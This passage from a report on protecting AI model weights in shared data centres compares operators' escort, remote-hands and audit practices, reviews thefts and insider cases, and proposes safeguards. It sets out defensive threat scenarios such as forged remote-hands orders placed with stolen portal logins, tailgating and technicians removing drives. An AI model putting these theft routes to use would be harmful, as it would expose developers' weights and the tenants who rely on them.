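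Visitors leaving an Equinix site return any temporary card and check out at the kiosk, at the security window or in a phone app. In an incident investigation, turnstile records and camera footage are better evidence of when a visitor left than an app check-out, which may show only when the visitor pressed the button.

### Who watches another tenant's guest

Equinix lets a permanent contact sign in up to five guests at a time. The guests' badges open nothing, and the contact must accompany them, so a guest cannot go through a locked door alone. In a shared hall, however, once the contact opens the door, the guest is in the aisle with every tenant's cabinets. The door reader presumably records only the contact's card, so an investigator would need the sign-in list and the camera footage to establish who else went in.

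A neighbour's own employee therefore watches its guest, and may have four other guests to watch and other work to do. The operator's staff can watch the aisle on camera. Equinix's published procedure has no step for telling other tenants that guests are present, so a developer renting a cabinet in the row would normally find out only by having someone there.

NEXTDC lets one escort bring eight guests. Its *Add-On Service Terms and Conditions* require the escort to stay with the guests and accept full responsibility for them. NEXTDC removes any guest it finds alone and denies them entry. Cologix also requires a badge holder to accompany visitors at all times, but it first asks an unaccompanied visitor to follow the rule and may remove anyone who continues to ignore it.

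The tenant receiving a visitor usually decides whether to pay for closer supervision, but it has a weak incentive to do so because its neighbours get much of the benefit. A developer cannot order a "stay" escort for another tenant's contractor. It can ask the operator to require supervision throughout the hall, or rent space without a shared aisle. QTS has a partial version of such a rule. It requires one of its managers or a permanent badge holder to supervise whenever customers or contractors work on site, though the badge holder can apparently be the tenant's own employee.

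| Operator | Guests and visitors | Contractors | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix | Up to five guests per contact, who must accompany them | Escort to the space or an access card; supervision is a separate order | With consent |
| QTS | Reservation and temporary badge; "drop" or "stay" escort for a fee | Same escorts; a manager or badge holder supervises work | Approved application and a security escort |
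| NEXTDC | Up to eight guests per escort | Unescorted after training, in the areas booked | With written consent; NEXTDC may review the images |
| Cologix | With a badge holder at all times | May hold badges in the tenant's name | With approval |
| DC BLOX | Photo ID and visitor badge; no escort rule in its published rules | Safety rules and, for disruptive work, a written method | Own equipment only |

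Smaller operators can have looser escort rules. Rack and Data's *How do I access my deployed equipment* gives unescorted access to customers who rent a quarter of a cabinet or more, and requires an escort for those who rent less. A cabinet divided into quarters may therefore have four tenants whose staff can all reach it unescorted. RAND asks for supervision of everyone who enters, but only at SL5.

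### A remote-hands request from order to record

Equinix calls its remote-hands service Smart Hands. A user of the tenant's portal account needs a specific permission to place an order, according to Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order*. The user chooses a type of work, selects the cage and, if necessary, the cabinet, and describes the job in writing. Software can also place orders, using a user's credentials, a client ID and a secret code, according to *Create Smart Hands Order*, Equinix's 2024 page for programmers.

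A real example shows how ordinary such an order looks. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the foundation behind Wikipedia, an engineer posted instructions he had written for Equinix's technicians. The instructions included a shipment number, the names and models of three network devices, their racks, and the ports in which to replace the transceivers (small plug-in parts that connect cables). For one device, the technicians were to "get rid of" the old parts. This order was harmless and nothing in it would alarm a technician, but an order to replace a storage drive could look almost the same.

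Equinix authenticates the order mainly through the user's login. The user can ask the technician to call a technical contact before starting work, but the same user chooses that contact, who need not have a portal account. The call helps to avoid mistakes but does little to expose an impostor.

Cologix has a better check for requests by telephone. Its staff hang up and call the number on file. If there are several, they first ask the caller whether to use the office, mobile or home number, but must not reveal the number itself. Cologix also refuses access requests by email. But the call-back seems to apply only to telephone requests, so someone with a stolen portal login could avoid it.

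Once an order is accepted, the technician can do almost anything that a tenant's own engineer could do by hand. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists installing, replacing and removing disk drives and memory as part of the service. *Order Types* allows a standard order to cover the removal of up to 100 rack units of equipment, more than two full 42-unit cabinets hold. Equinix also offers a "remote console", in which a technician uses an Equinix-owned laptop to give the tenant's engineer live access to a machine. Tenants should avoid typing administrator passwords through that laptop, because they cannot check what else is running on it.

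Most jobs have one technician, according to Equinix's *Smart Hands FAQs*. The tenant can exchange messages with the technician and, at some sites and for some types of order, watch by video. Afterwards the tenant receives a survey and can reopen the order if something is wrong. The published procedure does not include an inspection by a second technician, so checking the result is up to the tenant.

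The order history shows what the tenant asked for. For a fixed fee, the tenant can also order a report of who entered its cage and when. Neither records what the technician did at the rack. Photographs taken before and after the work would help, as would the server's log, which can show when a drive disappeared or a new device was connected.

### Failed drives

Replacing a failed drive is the routine job most likely to put model weights in someone else's hands. The tenant ships a new drive to the site, and a technician swaps it for the failed one. Equinix's *Return Material Authorizations (RMA)* says most sites hold shipments for only five business days, and advises tenants to schedule the outgoing shipment no more than five days after installation. The failed drive can therefore spend days outside the server before it leaves the building.

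A faulty drive may go back to the manufacturer, which often wants it in exchange for a replacement under warranty. KINX, a Korean operator, includes this exchange in its *Remote Hands Service*, so its technicians handle both the new part and the old one. Equinix offers destruction by authorised partners at some sites, but the partners destroy the drive off site and the tenant gets a certificate afterwards. The certificate is useful evidence of destruction, particularly if it lists serial numbers, but it cannot show whether someone copied the drive on the way.

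Storage systems often spread a file across many drives, so a stolen drive may hold only part of a model, but it may also hold an entire checkpoint or a cached copy. The technician would not normally know which. If the tenant has not encrypted the drive, how much of the model a theft exposes depends on chance.

### Entry that the tenant did not request

Operators sometimes need to enter without an order. A tenant can restrict routine visits by Equinix's staff, but Equinix keeps its right of emergency entry, which is reasonable when there is smoke or a leak.

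Cologix goes further and requires a tenant that supplies its own cabinet to give the operations staff a copy of the keys. If a tenant fails to remove disconnected or unused equipment from a cage or suite, Cologix may remove it without notice. This rule is meant to keep the space tidy and safe, but a disconnected server awaiting repair can still contain the weights.

At NEXTDC, staff need access to the rack even to reset a circuit breaker, because they must first do a visual inspection. They are not supposed to touch anything during the inspection. A tenant can limit the risk by unlocking the cabinet only for that inspection and, if the site can arrange it, having the technician report on a video call.

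### A neighbour's employee who strays

The operator's locked doors should keep another tenant's engineer out of a developer's hall or cage, but she can get past one by following someone who has permission to enter. EdgeCore's *Badge Use Policy* requires everyone to badge in separately and forbids people to hold secure doors open for anyone, however familiar or senior. The rule is sensible, but it relies on people being willing to shut the door on a colleague.

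EdgeConneX reinforces its version with a technical control called anti-passback. The access system tracks which area each person should be in. If someone follows another person through a door without using the reader, the follower's PIN no longer matches their location, and the system disables it. The operator runs this control too. It may take effect only when the intruder reaches the next reader, so it can limit how far she gets but not prevent the first entry.

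In a shared row, a visitor is allowed to use the aisle, so the developer's cabinet lock is the first barrier. If the lock fails, the developer depends on encryption and on someone noticing the visitor. At NEXTDC's three regional sites without round-the-clock staff, people monitor the cameras remotely. They may see an intruder promptly, but a guard will probably take longer to arrive than at a staffed site.

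QTS forbids people to touch, inspect or document equipment that their contract does not cover. Cologix ends the access of badge holders who eavesdrop or gather intelligence. These rules should deter an employee who is merely curious, but they are less likely to deter someone who took the job to get into the building, and operators can only punish violations they detect. Cologix promises to tell customers about a security breach that affects their space, but it may not count a failed attempt to open a cabinet as a breach.

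### An operator's technician acting alone

Suppose a technician arrives with a valid order to replace one failed drive, but also removes a healthy drive or plugs a small device into a spare port. Door controls don't help, because his badge is valid and he is allowed to be there. Supervision should stop him, and the tenant has to arrange it by sending an employee, ordering the two-person rule or watching the work.

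Video is the cheapest of these, but it shows only what is in front of the camera. The technician may also be a subcontractor. NEXTDC's *Non standard Remote Hands Terms and Conditions* allow the company to subcontract any of this work, though it remains liable for it. A tenant should ask who will do the work and whether they undergo the same background checks as the operator's employees.

If nobody is supervising, the server can still raise an alarm when a drive disappears unexpectedly. The tenant should route that alarm to someone who can call the site before the technician leaves the building. Encryption should make the stolen drive useless, and seals may reveal a device in a port that should be empty. A ten-minute job that took an hour also needs an explanation, but time in the cage can be measured properly only with an exit reader.

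The operator, which employs the technician, supplies the door records and footage. This is usually fine, since the operator also wants to catch a thief. But if several of the operator's staff are involved, the tenant needs its own evidence from the server log and its own cameras.

### A forged but well-formed request

In the third case, everyone in the building is honest. An attacker steals the login of a tenant's employee who can order remote hands, and uses it to ask a technician to remove a drive and ship it to an address described as the manufacturer's repair centre. The order has the right cabinet number and a plausible scope of work. The technician follows it, the shipping staff find a matching ticket, and a courier takes the drive away.

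Authenticating the order should stop this. The operator runs the portal, while the tenant decides who can use it and has to protect their logins. Attackers have stolen customer-portal credentials from two Asian operators, GDS and ST Telemedia. Two-factor login makes stolen credentials harder to use, but it does not help if the attacker controls an employee's computer after the employee has signed in.

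The attacker could book a visit instead. With an administrator's stolen login, he could add himself as a vendor's engineer, receive the QR code and ask Equinix to open the cabinet. He would pass the ID check because the booking would be in his real name. This is riskier for him than ordering a shipment, because the booking would record his name and cameras would record his face, though a false identity document could hide his name.

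If authentication fails, the remaining chance of stopping the theft is that someone finds the order strange. An email notice could alert the tenant, but the person placing a Smart Hands order also chooses who gets the notices. NEXTDC's terms for non-standard work require the customer to promise that it is authorised to make the request. That promise helps decide who pays for a mistake, but it doesn't help anyone detect a forged request. The developer would then depend on the drive's encryption, or on its server alarm alerting someone before the courier arrives.

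A call-back to a number the attacker cannot change would be the best additional control. Requiring two technicians would add little, because both would carry out the false order in good faith.

### Why operators allow flexible access

Operators have good reasons not to make every visit difficult. Most tenants fear downtime more than theft, and a failed machine may need attention at any hour. Equinix lists emergency repair and cover for absent IT staff among the most common uses of remote hands. For the same reason, NEXTDC gives approved service providers unescorted access to the areas named in a signed letter from the customer.

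Escorts also take up staff time. If every contractor needed one throughout the visit, the operator would have to hire more people or make tenants wait. Some tenants would then grant permanent badges more freely, which could leave the building less secure.

These arguments are weaker for an AI developer with many interchangeable servers. If one fails, the cluster can often continue without it until the tenant's own engineer arrives. A developer with a single server in a distant city may have to accept remote hands for urgent work. It can still set different rules for different jobs. For example, it might let a technician restart the server on request but require further approval to open it.

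### Safeguards a tenant can add

Call-back approval should come first, because it addresses the forged request at little cost. The tenant and the operator agree on a short list of phone numbers, which nobody can change through the portal alone. Before opening the cage, removing equipment or accepting a shipment from it, the operator calls one of these numbers and reads out the order, and someone other than the person who placed it approves it. The tenant should occasionally submit a test order to check that the operator calls, and should let only a few people order remote hands.

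For sensitive work, the tenant can ask for two technicians. Two people are less likely to make a mistake, and a thief would need a willing colleague or a moment alone. As with the two-person rule, it is safer if one of the two is the tenant's own employee. Equinix assigns extra technicians at the site's discretion and charges for each one's time, so the tenant should arrange for the second technician before an emergency.

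A tenant can also have an employee escort all its contractors from the entrance to the exit. The escort needs to understand the job, or a contractor could install the wrong part in front of them without their noticing. The escort cannot supervise another tenant's visitors, but can report one who is unaccompanied. At NEXTDC, the customer has to unlock the rack for its contractors, in person or remotely. Remote unlocking gives the tenant a final chance to refuse access, even when it has nobody at the site.

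Numbered seals on cabinets, drive bays and unused ports make tampering easier to detect. The tenant should keep the list of numbers off site and ask for a photograph of the seals before and after each job. A technician who has to break a seal fits a new one afterwards and reports its number.

The tenant can also forbid technicians to remove any storage media from its space. A failed drive then stays in its slot, or in a locked box in the cage, until a tenant employee collects or destroys it. Hardware vendors commonly sell a warranty option that lets customers keep failed drives instead of returning them. The operator should attach the rule to the cage in its records, so that it applies to every order, including one from an administrator. At a site with rules like Cologix's, the tenant also needs a written exception for disconnected equipment, or staff could remove the drives when clearing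 the space.

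## What audits and certificates show about a facility

A tenant can add its own locks and seals, but it still relies on the operator to check visitors, keep records and cancel the badges of staff who leave. The tenant can rarely watch this work itself, so most large operators hire outside auditors and share the resulting reports and certificates with customers. A SOC 2 report is usually the most informative of these, because the full version can describe each test and its result.

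### How a SOC 2 audit works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports. One criterion is that a company restricts physical access to authorised people. The criteria are broad, so operators can meet the same one with quite different controls. The operator describes its service and lists the controls it claims meet each criterion. The auditor judges whether the description is accurate and whether the controls would meet the criteria if they worked.

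For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses only whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year.

Telehouse has a Type 1 report on its London data centres (Telehouse, 2026). Its auditor, BDO, examined the design of the controls as of 28 February 2026 and gave no opinion on how well they operated. Telehouse requires visitors to show photo identification, records the ID number and the times of entry and exit, and keeps camera footage for at least 30 days. The report is good evidence that Telehouse had these procedures, but not that guards followed them.

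The controls in an audit report are worth reading as well as the auditor's opinion. Telehouse's table cites only one control, an insurance policy, for the criterion on monitoring systems for anomalies. This is probably a clerical error, since Telehouse says elsewhere that guards monitor the door alarms around the clock.

Digital Realty has a Type 2 report for 2023. Its auditor, Schellman, questioned staff, observed procedures and inspected records, using samples where there were many. "No exceptions noted" beside a test means Schellman found no deviation in what it checked. An exception might be a badge that still worked a week after its holder left. An auditor can report an exception and still give a favourable opinion if it judges that the company met the criterion overall, so a tenant should read the individual results.

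Schellman signed the report in March 2024. A tenant that read it at the end of that year would have had no audited evidence about the previous 12 months. Operators often cover such gaps with a letter saying that nothing important has changed, but the auditor does not check the letter.

### What the auditor checked at Digital Realty

Every test that Schellman carried out had a clean result, but some of the tests were much stronger than others.

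One of the stronger tests covered employees and contractors who had left. For a sample of them, Schellman compared the termination notice, the access-removal ticket and the data centre's access list, and confirmed that each person had lost access within one business day of the notice. Schellman also sampled requests for new access and confirmed that the right person had approved each one.

The evidence on visitors is weaker. Schellman observed the access controls at each site and confirmed that there were visitor logs and that visitors were escorted "as needed", but did not sample the visitor records. Observation shows that the procedure worked while an auditor was present, and "as needed" leaves so much discretion that it is hard to say what would break the rule.

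Schellman confirmed that cameras were in place and looked at stored images to check that the system kept footage for 90 days, or for the legal maximum if that was shorter. These checks don't establish whether anyone could recognise a face in the footage.

Schellman also inspected background checks for a sample of employees hired during the year. That test doesn't cover contractors, or an employee who passed a check ten years ago and has since run into debt. Digital Realty reviews once a year which of its employees and contractors can enter customers' suites. The review should catch people who no longer need access, but not an insider whose job still requires it.

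### A clean sample of 25 visits

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 visits in a year, and 1% of the visit records have a fault, such as a missing approval. If an auditor picks 25 records at random, each has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 25 are sound is 0.99 to the power 25, or about 78%. In that case, the auditor would miss the faults and report no exceptions.

| Faulty records among 10,000 | Chance of missing them all with 25 records | With 299 records |
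|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 97% |
| 100 (1%) | 78% | 5% |
| 500 (5%) | 28% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 7% | Under 0.1% |

If a random sample of 25 records is clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 11%, or roughly 1,100 visits a year. This is because a sample of that size would be clean only about one time in 20 if 11.3% of the records were faulty. The result rules out a widespread failure of the sign-in procedure, but the auditor would need 299 records to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of visits.

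A larger sample does little to catch a single malicious visit. In a sample of 25 records, the chance of including that visit is one in 400, and its record would probably look normal even if the auditor picked it. If an attacker books a visit with an administrator's stolen login, the auditor has no exception to find, because the guard followed the procedure.

Auditors are more likely to find faults if they sample the kinds of visit where faults are most likely. If all 100 faults were among 1,000 night-time visits, a sample of 25 night-time visits would have only about a 7% chance of missing them all. Where the records are electronic, software can compare every visit with its approval. If the operator shares the records, a tenant can also check all of its own visitors against its bookings. CoreSite, for example, says its visitor log can support customers' external audits.

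Readers cannot repeat this calculation for the tests in Digital Realty's report, because the test descriptions refer only to "a sample" without giving its size. Schellman says it used professional judgement to decide how many items to sample.

### Duties that return to the tenant

Telehouse's report depends on complementary user controls. It assumes that tenants authorise the employees who visit and give Telehouse an up-to-date list of them. BDO's favourable opinion holds only if tenants do this, and BDO did not check whether they did. If a developer forgets to remove a dismissed engineer from its list, he could get in even though Telehouse's controls worked as designed.

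An operator can also declare a criterion not applicable. Telehouse did this for the criterion that a company must make data unreadable before it stops protecting the equipment that holds it, because Telehouse's colocation service does not include destruction. A tenant at Telehouse therefore needs its own evidence of what happened to a failed drive. Digital Realty has a disposal procedure, which Schellman tested by inspecting one example ticket.

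Subcontractors create another gap in audits. The auditor can test a subcontractor's controls, or leave them out and assume that they work. Flexential, a data centre and cloud company, used Equinix and the Westin Building for colocation and BAE Systems for security monitoring (Flexential, 2020). Its auditor described those companies' controls as necessary for Flexential to meet its own commitments. Flexential also relied on Equinix to house its European cloud equipment (Flexential, 2022). ColoHouse, another data centre company, depended on Digital Realty for its guards and doors in 2018.

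A developer that rents from a GPU cloud may need two reports, because the cloud company's report can leave out the building and the data centre operator's leaves out the servers. The developer has to check that both reports cover the right address and the same months. It may have to get the operator's report through the cloud company.

An audit's value also depends on which services it covers. Digital Realty's audit covers suites and cabinets, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. It excludes every other service, so it doesn't cover remote hands. A developer can't use the clean results as evidence that technicians replace the right drive or refuse a forged order.

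### ISO/IEC 27001, PCI DSS and NIST SP 800-53

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls and records its choices in a statement of applicability. An accredited body then certifies that the company's management system meets the standard. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Equinix runs until 30 December 2026, subject to annual surveillance audits. It names the sites it covers and, unlike Digital Realty's SOC 2 report, includes remote hands and cross-connects.

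The certificate contains no test results. A tenant that wants to know which controls Equinix chose has to ask for the statement of applicability, but that document won't show how often staff broke the rules.

PCI DSS is more specific about physical access. In areas where systems handle card data, companies must authorise visitors in advance and escort them at all times. They must also keep the visitor log for at least three months and have cameras or entry-control records for the most sensitive areas. A hall of AI servers normally holds no card data, so these rules may not apply inside it. Visa's *Data Security* reminds companies to list every facility that an assessment covers, including data centres, so a tenant can at least check whether its building is on the list.

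PCI DSS has extra rules for providers with several customers, but these cover customers who share computing resources, such as servers or databases. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1*, they do not apply to companies that offer only colocation. A colocation operator can therefore comply with PCI DSS without anyone having tested whether one tenant can reach another's cabinet through the floor.

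PCI DSS is most useful to an AI developer for how it divides responsibilities. Its guidance, as reproduced by Securitm, suggests a matrix that shows whether the provider, the customer or both must meet each requirement. For shared requirements, the two sides should also agree who does which part. Zayo's *PCI-DSS v4.0 Service Provider Responsibility Matrix* (2025) follows this format, but warns that the customer keeps ultimate responsibility for its own compliance. DataHouse's *PCI-DSS Financial Data Security* describes a simpler "physical only" split for colocation customers, who manage the systems and applications.

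A customer can rely on a provider's assessment for the controls that the provider runs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells its customers to use its PCI DSS attestation as evidence of physical security and to record in a matrix who is responsible for each control. A developer could ask for a similar matrix for model weights. In one row, the operator might be responsible for keeping camera footage of the cage, the tenant for reviewing it after each remote-hands job, and both for preserving it after an incident.

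The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Its physical controls cover access lists, entry logs, visitor records, monitoring and the delivery and removal of equipment. Many leave blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review the logs or when visitors need an escort. Organisations may choose strict or loose values, so a claim to follow the catalogue means little without those values. Proposals for AI-specific additions exist, but the general version's highest baseline already requires access control for the system itself as well as the building, which is useful where tenants share a building.

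Digital Realty maps its controls to NIST's moderate baseline, one level below the high baseline, in a part of the report that Schellman did not examine. For delivery and removal, it cites door controls, access approvals and cameras, but no inventory of the equipment that left. The mapping covers only physical controls, so it omits NIST's requirement to screen staff, which is in a different part of the catalogue.

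| Subject | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | PCI DSS | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | The operator's own rule | Controlled entry, based on the operator's risks | Approval, badge and constant escort in card-data areas | Escort in cases the organisation defines |
| Logs | The operator's own rule; the auditor may observe or sample | No fixed period for keeping them | Visitor log for at least three months | Entry and visitor records; the organisation sets review intervals |
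| Cameras | 30 days of footage at Telehouse, 90 at Digital Realty | Monitoring of premises; no fixed period for footage | Cameras or entry-control records in sensitive areas, for three months | Alarms and surveillance equipment from the moderate baseline |
| Staff screening | Sample of new employees at Digital Realty | Checks in proportion to the risk | Before hiring people who will have access to card-data systems | Before granting access; repeated when the organisation requires |

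### Cameras that pass an audit but miss the face

Equipment can pass an audit and still be of little use in an investigation. *Securing Data Centers*, a report for the Security Industry Association (SIA) (Dunton, 2025), describes cameras mounted 18 feet (5.5 metres) high that owners expect to recognise faces. At that height, a camera points down at about 44 degrees to view the face of someone standing four metres away, so a cap could easily hide it. Schellman's test at Digital Realty confirmed that the cameras were present and recording, but such a test would not necessarily detect this problem.

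Dunton found that incompatible access systems in buildings with several tenants lead to "reader farms", groups of card readers needed because no single reader works for everyone. If each reader has its own log, an investigator may have to combine several logs to work out who came through a door. Some operators also discovered missing or wrongly installed components only after the warranty had expired, when they had little chance of recovering the cost.

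These findings are plausible but don't show how common the faults are. Dunton drew on the views of manufacturers, installers and data centre operators, but does not say how many she consulted or name the sites. SIA is a trade association for the security industry, and its members would gain from the larger budgets and earlier involvement that she recommends. Dunton is also managing partner of a security firm. Sponsors supported the report, and non-members pay $99 for it. Her claims about technical faults are easier to trust than her general case for spending more, because a tenant can check them by asking to see a frame of footage from its own door.

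The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) sets out 12 general principles. It calls for security staff to take part before anyone signs a lease, and to consider current and future neighbours. This is good advice for tenants too, since they have the most influence over cameras and cage walls before they sign. But the principles are mainly for owners and do not divide duties between operator and tenant.

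One principle is that protections should be on by default and need no extra effort. Operators usually sell exit readers and two-person entry as custom orders, which fits poorly with this. But another principle is to avoid more friction than the risk justifies, and a tenant with a few web servers may reasonably not want a two-person rule. A fair compromise would be for operators to include exit readers and usable camera angles as standard, and keep two-person entry optional for tenants with more to lose.

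### The case for certificates and their limits

Certificates have advantages over a tenant's own inspection. An auditor can examine records about every tenant's visitors, which no single tenant could reasonably demand to see. The auditor also has a professional reputation to protect, although the operator chooses and pays the auditor.

Shared standards make operators easier to compare, provided the tenant reads the details, such as how long each operator keeps camera footage. If a developer discovers a theft after two months, Digital Realty's German sites should still have the footage unless local law requires earlier deletion, but Telehouse may already have erased it.

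A single audit also means that fewer outsiders enter the building. If 100 tenants each sent three inspectors a year, 300 more people would enter, some of them working for a developer's competitors. The prospect of an audit may also discourage cuts to security spending. Dunton writes that data centres cut their security budgets less often than other industries do, partly because cuts can cause problems with audits and compliance.

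Audits and certificates help most against carelessness and opportunistic crime. A spy who wants one developer's weights can take a job with the operator, pass the background check and wait for a valid work order. Schellman warns on Equinix's certificate that its audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity". An audit also tests the controls that the operator offers to customers in general, so it may not cover a custom lock or special call-back rule that the developer depends on. A right for the developer to inspect its own arrangements would help to fill that gap.

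A developer can still use audits to rule operators out. It has good reason to reject an operator that has no recent Type 2 report or refuses to show the test results under a confidentiality agreement.

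## Recorded thefts, intrusions and insider cases

Auditors usually test an operator's controls under ordinary conditions. Thefts and break-ins are evidence of how those controls hold up against someone determined to get past them, and of how much operators tell their tenants afterwards. There are few public cases, and most of the physical ones are nearly 20 years old, so they are better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail.

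### Stolen logins at GDS and ST Telemedia

In February 2023 Bloomberg reported that hackers had obtained emails and passwords for the customer-support websites of two of Asia's largest data centre operators, GDS Holdings of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) of Singapore. The theft affected about 2,000 customers, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Alibaba, whose logins were among those stolen. The hackers had entered the accounts of at least five customers: China's main foreign exchange and debt trading platform and four Indian organisations.

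These claims came from Resecurity, a security company that said it had infiltrated the hacking group. According to its *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations*, Resecurity first warned two operators in September 2021. It thought the hackers had probably got in through a vulnerable helpdesk system connected to other applications in one case. They took more than 2,000 records from one operator, presumably including passwords, phone numbers and ID card references, and 1,210 from the other.

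Both operators forced customers to change their passwords in January 2023, about 16 months after the first warning. The hackers then put the data up for sale. Computing's *Data centre hacks affect Apple, Microsoft and more* reports a price of $175,000. The data later appeared on another forum for free.

Resecurity also said that the hackers had extracted a list of cameras monitoring data centre environments, with identifiers for their video streams. Data Center Dynamics reported that there were about 30,000 cameras, many with passwords such as "admin". Resecurity got this material by dealing with a hacker, and the operators did not respond to the company about it. Resecurity wrote that someone could use the details to watch customers' equipment, but did not show that anyone had.

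The operators disputed how serious this was. GDS acknowledged that hackers had breached a support website in 2021 and said it had fixed the weakness. STT GDC said it had found no evidence of a breach of its portal that year, and that the logins were outdated and incomplete. Both said customers' IT systems and data were not at risk. Several customers, including Tencent and Wells Fargo, said the operator had no access to their data.

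Resecurity sells protection against such attacks, and some of the affected companies were its customers, so it had an interest in making the incident sound serious. But Bloomberg reviewed hundreds of pages of documents, and GDS admitted the breach, so the theft of logins is well supported, at least at GDS. The camera claim is weaker because it rests on material from a hacker. The operators' assurances about customers' data are plausible, but they do not rule out that someone could have used a stolen login to reach the servers in person.

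### Why a customer portal is part of physical security

GDS said its application was limited to "non-critical service functions", such as support tickets, maintenance reports and scheduling equipment deliveries. At a data centre, those functions affect who and what enters the building, because guards and technicians act on the bookings and orders they receive.

Computing reported that the two operators' websites controlled who could physically reach the equipment. Resecurity and four affected American customers called the danger "unusual and serious". The hackers had also checked whether the remote hands service was available and compromised an internal email account used to register visitors. Resecurity did not report that the hackers had sent a visitor or ordered any work. Even so, a list of a tenant's equipment and the names of the people who manage it would help someone prepare a convincing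 false order.

According to GDS, requests through the portal "typically require offline follow up and confirmation". Such a call-back should catch most forged orders, though "typically" implies that some requests may not be confirmed. Confirmation is less reliable if the customer calls the operator instead, because a caller with stolen ID details might pass as the customer.

Customers shared responsibility for keeping the logins safe. GDS said that one customer had failed to reset a former employee's password, which led GDS to force a reset for every user. But customers can act only if they know about the problem, and some told Resecurity that they had never received a warning.

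### Robberies and break-ins, 2004 to 2008

Robbers broke into C I Host, a colocation company in Chicago, on 2 October 2007. It was at least the fourth forced intrusion there in two years (Goodin, 2007, The Register). The company told customers in a letter that at least two masked intruders had cut into reinforced walls with a power saw and attacked the night manager with a Taser and a blunt instrument (quoted by mariushm in *Datacenter Robbed for the Fourth Time in Two Years*). *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead* (ITBusiness.ca) reports that they also forced an employee to use the fingerprint scanner.

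Miner (2007) reported in the Chicago Reader that thieves took about 20 servers. The often-quoted $15,000 figure covers only one customer's loss. C I Host's chief executive estimated that the equipment would cost between $50,000 and $100,000 new.

C I Host had added overnight staff after a break-in in 2005, when someone cut through a wall, possibly over seven hours. Having staff there at night makes that kind of break-in much harder, but it also meant that the robbers in 2007 had someone they could force to open the door. A fingerprint reader confirms a person's identity, but not whether they are acting freely. A duress code, which opens the door while silently raising an alarm, would at least have let staff call for help.

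Several customers said that C I Host took days to admit the robbery. One of them, Nick Krapf, learned that his servers were gone only when he told the company he was coming to collect them, according to *Colocation providers reflect on robbery at CI Host*. Miller (2007), in *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*, reported that the company's lawyer said the thieves probably knew the building and how the company operated. That could describe an insider or someone who had robbed the place before.

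Two months later, robbers talked their way into a Verizon Business data centre in London. Three to five men dressed as police officers arrived at about 9 pm, said they were investigating reports of people on the roof, and tied up the five staff, according to The Register (2007). Someone called the real police just after 10 pm. The men took motherboards and other hardware, which Data Center Knowledge's *'Ocean's 11' Data Center Robbery in London* (2007) estimated to be worth more than $4 million.

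Verizon acknowledged only a "service interruption" and would not say what the robbers had taken, though they were not thought to have taken any data, according to The Register's *Data centre looted in multimillion pound overnight heist* (2007). Any private communication between Verizon and its tenants about the robbery is not public. A reader at an investment bank told The Register that his company was having major network outages, so at least some people outside Verizon noticed the effects before they had a full explanation.

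Three days before the London robbery, a former colocation customer entered space that Verizon rented inside a Telia data centre in Denmark. Verizon confirmed in Data Center Knowledge's *Verizon Colo Theft in Denmark* (2007) that the customer took back equipment that creditors had seized. Verizon said the theft did not affect its customers' services or data, but did not say how the intruder got in. The case is a good reason for an operator to cancel a tenant's badges and visitor rights as soon as the tenancy ends or a dispute over equipment begins.

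Data Center Knowledge's *Another UK Colo Theft Hobbles* (2008) counted five thefts from London-area colocation sites in less than two years. During a 2006 theft at Easynet, nobody challenged the thieves because they apparently had valid swipe cards. How they got the cards is not public. In 2008, a theft at Cable & Wireless's Watford site stopped the Financial Times from updating its website, although the newspaper's staff heard that the thieves had not taken its own servers.

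The thieves in these cases seem to have wanted hardware, or in the Danish case to get hardware back. A thief today could still end up with a model by accident if the stolen servers contained unencrypted weights.

### Contractors, former employees and stolen servers since 2025

Organised thieves now target equipment on its way to AI data centres. They stole more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit between June and October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which cites a report by NBC. They often break into the online accounts of freight brokers or carriers, look up shipments, and then pose as a shipping company to collect the load. An intruder could similarly use a stolen portal login to book a false visit to a data centre.

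Fortune (2026) reported that cargo thefts of all kinds fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, but their average value rose from around $200,000 to nearly $275,000. New servers normally contain no weights, so their theft mainly causes financial loss and delay. Servers that have already run a model are a greater risk when they move between sites or go for disposal.

The US Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea in Theft and Sale of Hundreds of Government-Issued Phones* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which a driver for Wisetek, which handles retired IT equipment, pleaded guilty in connection with the theft and sale of hundreds of government-issued devices awaiting destruction. One of the jobs he stole from included 70 servers, but it is unclear whether he took any. Resource Recycling reported that clients received certificates stating that the devices had been wiped. Court documents later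 described thousands of devices that had received little or no data destruction, and many are still missing.

The Wisetek case is the best evidence here for destroying drives on site, because a tenant with a destruction certificate would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Also in 2025, a company that hosted US government data in Ashburn, Virginia, fired twin brothers after discovering that one had a criminal conviction. Both had gone to prison for an earlier intrusion into State Department systems. According to a Justice Department statement quoted by Fixed Intel, they began attacking the company's computers immediately after the remote meeting where they were fired. They wiped customers' databases, and the attack led to a criminal conviction in 2026.

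Better screening might have kept the brothers out, and the company should have cut off their access before the meeting. Digital Realty's auditor accepted a practice of removing door access within one business day of a termination notice. That is much too slow for an angry employee who has just been fired, though it is quick enough for one who leaves on good terms.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia AI chips to China, according to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026). The charges concern export controls and smuggling, and remain allegations. Prosecutors say that the men set up dummy servers to deceive compliance auditors, and that people used hair dryers to remove and replace labels. If this is true, a tenant checking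 its own equipment should check each server's identity electronically as well as reading the serial number on the case.

### United States v. Linwei Ding

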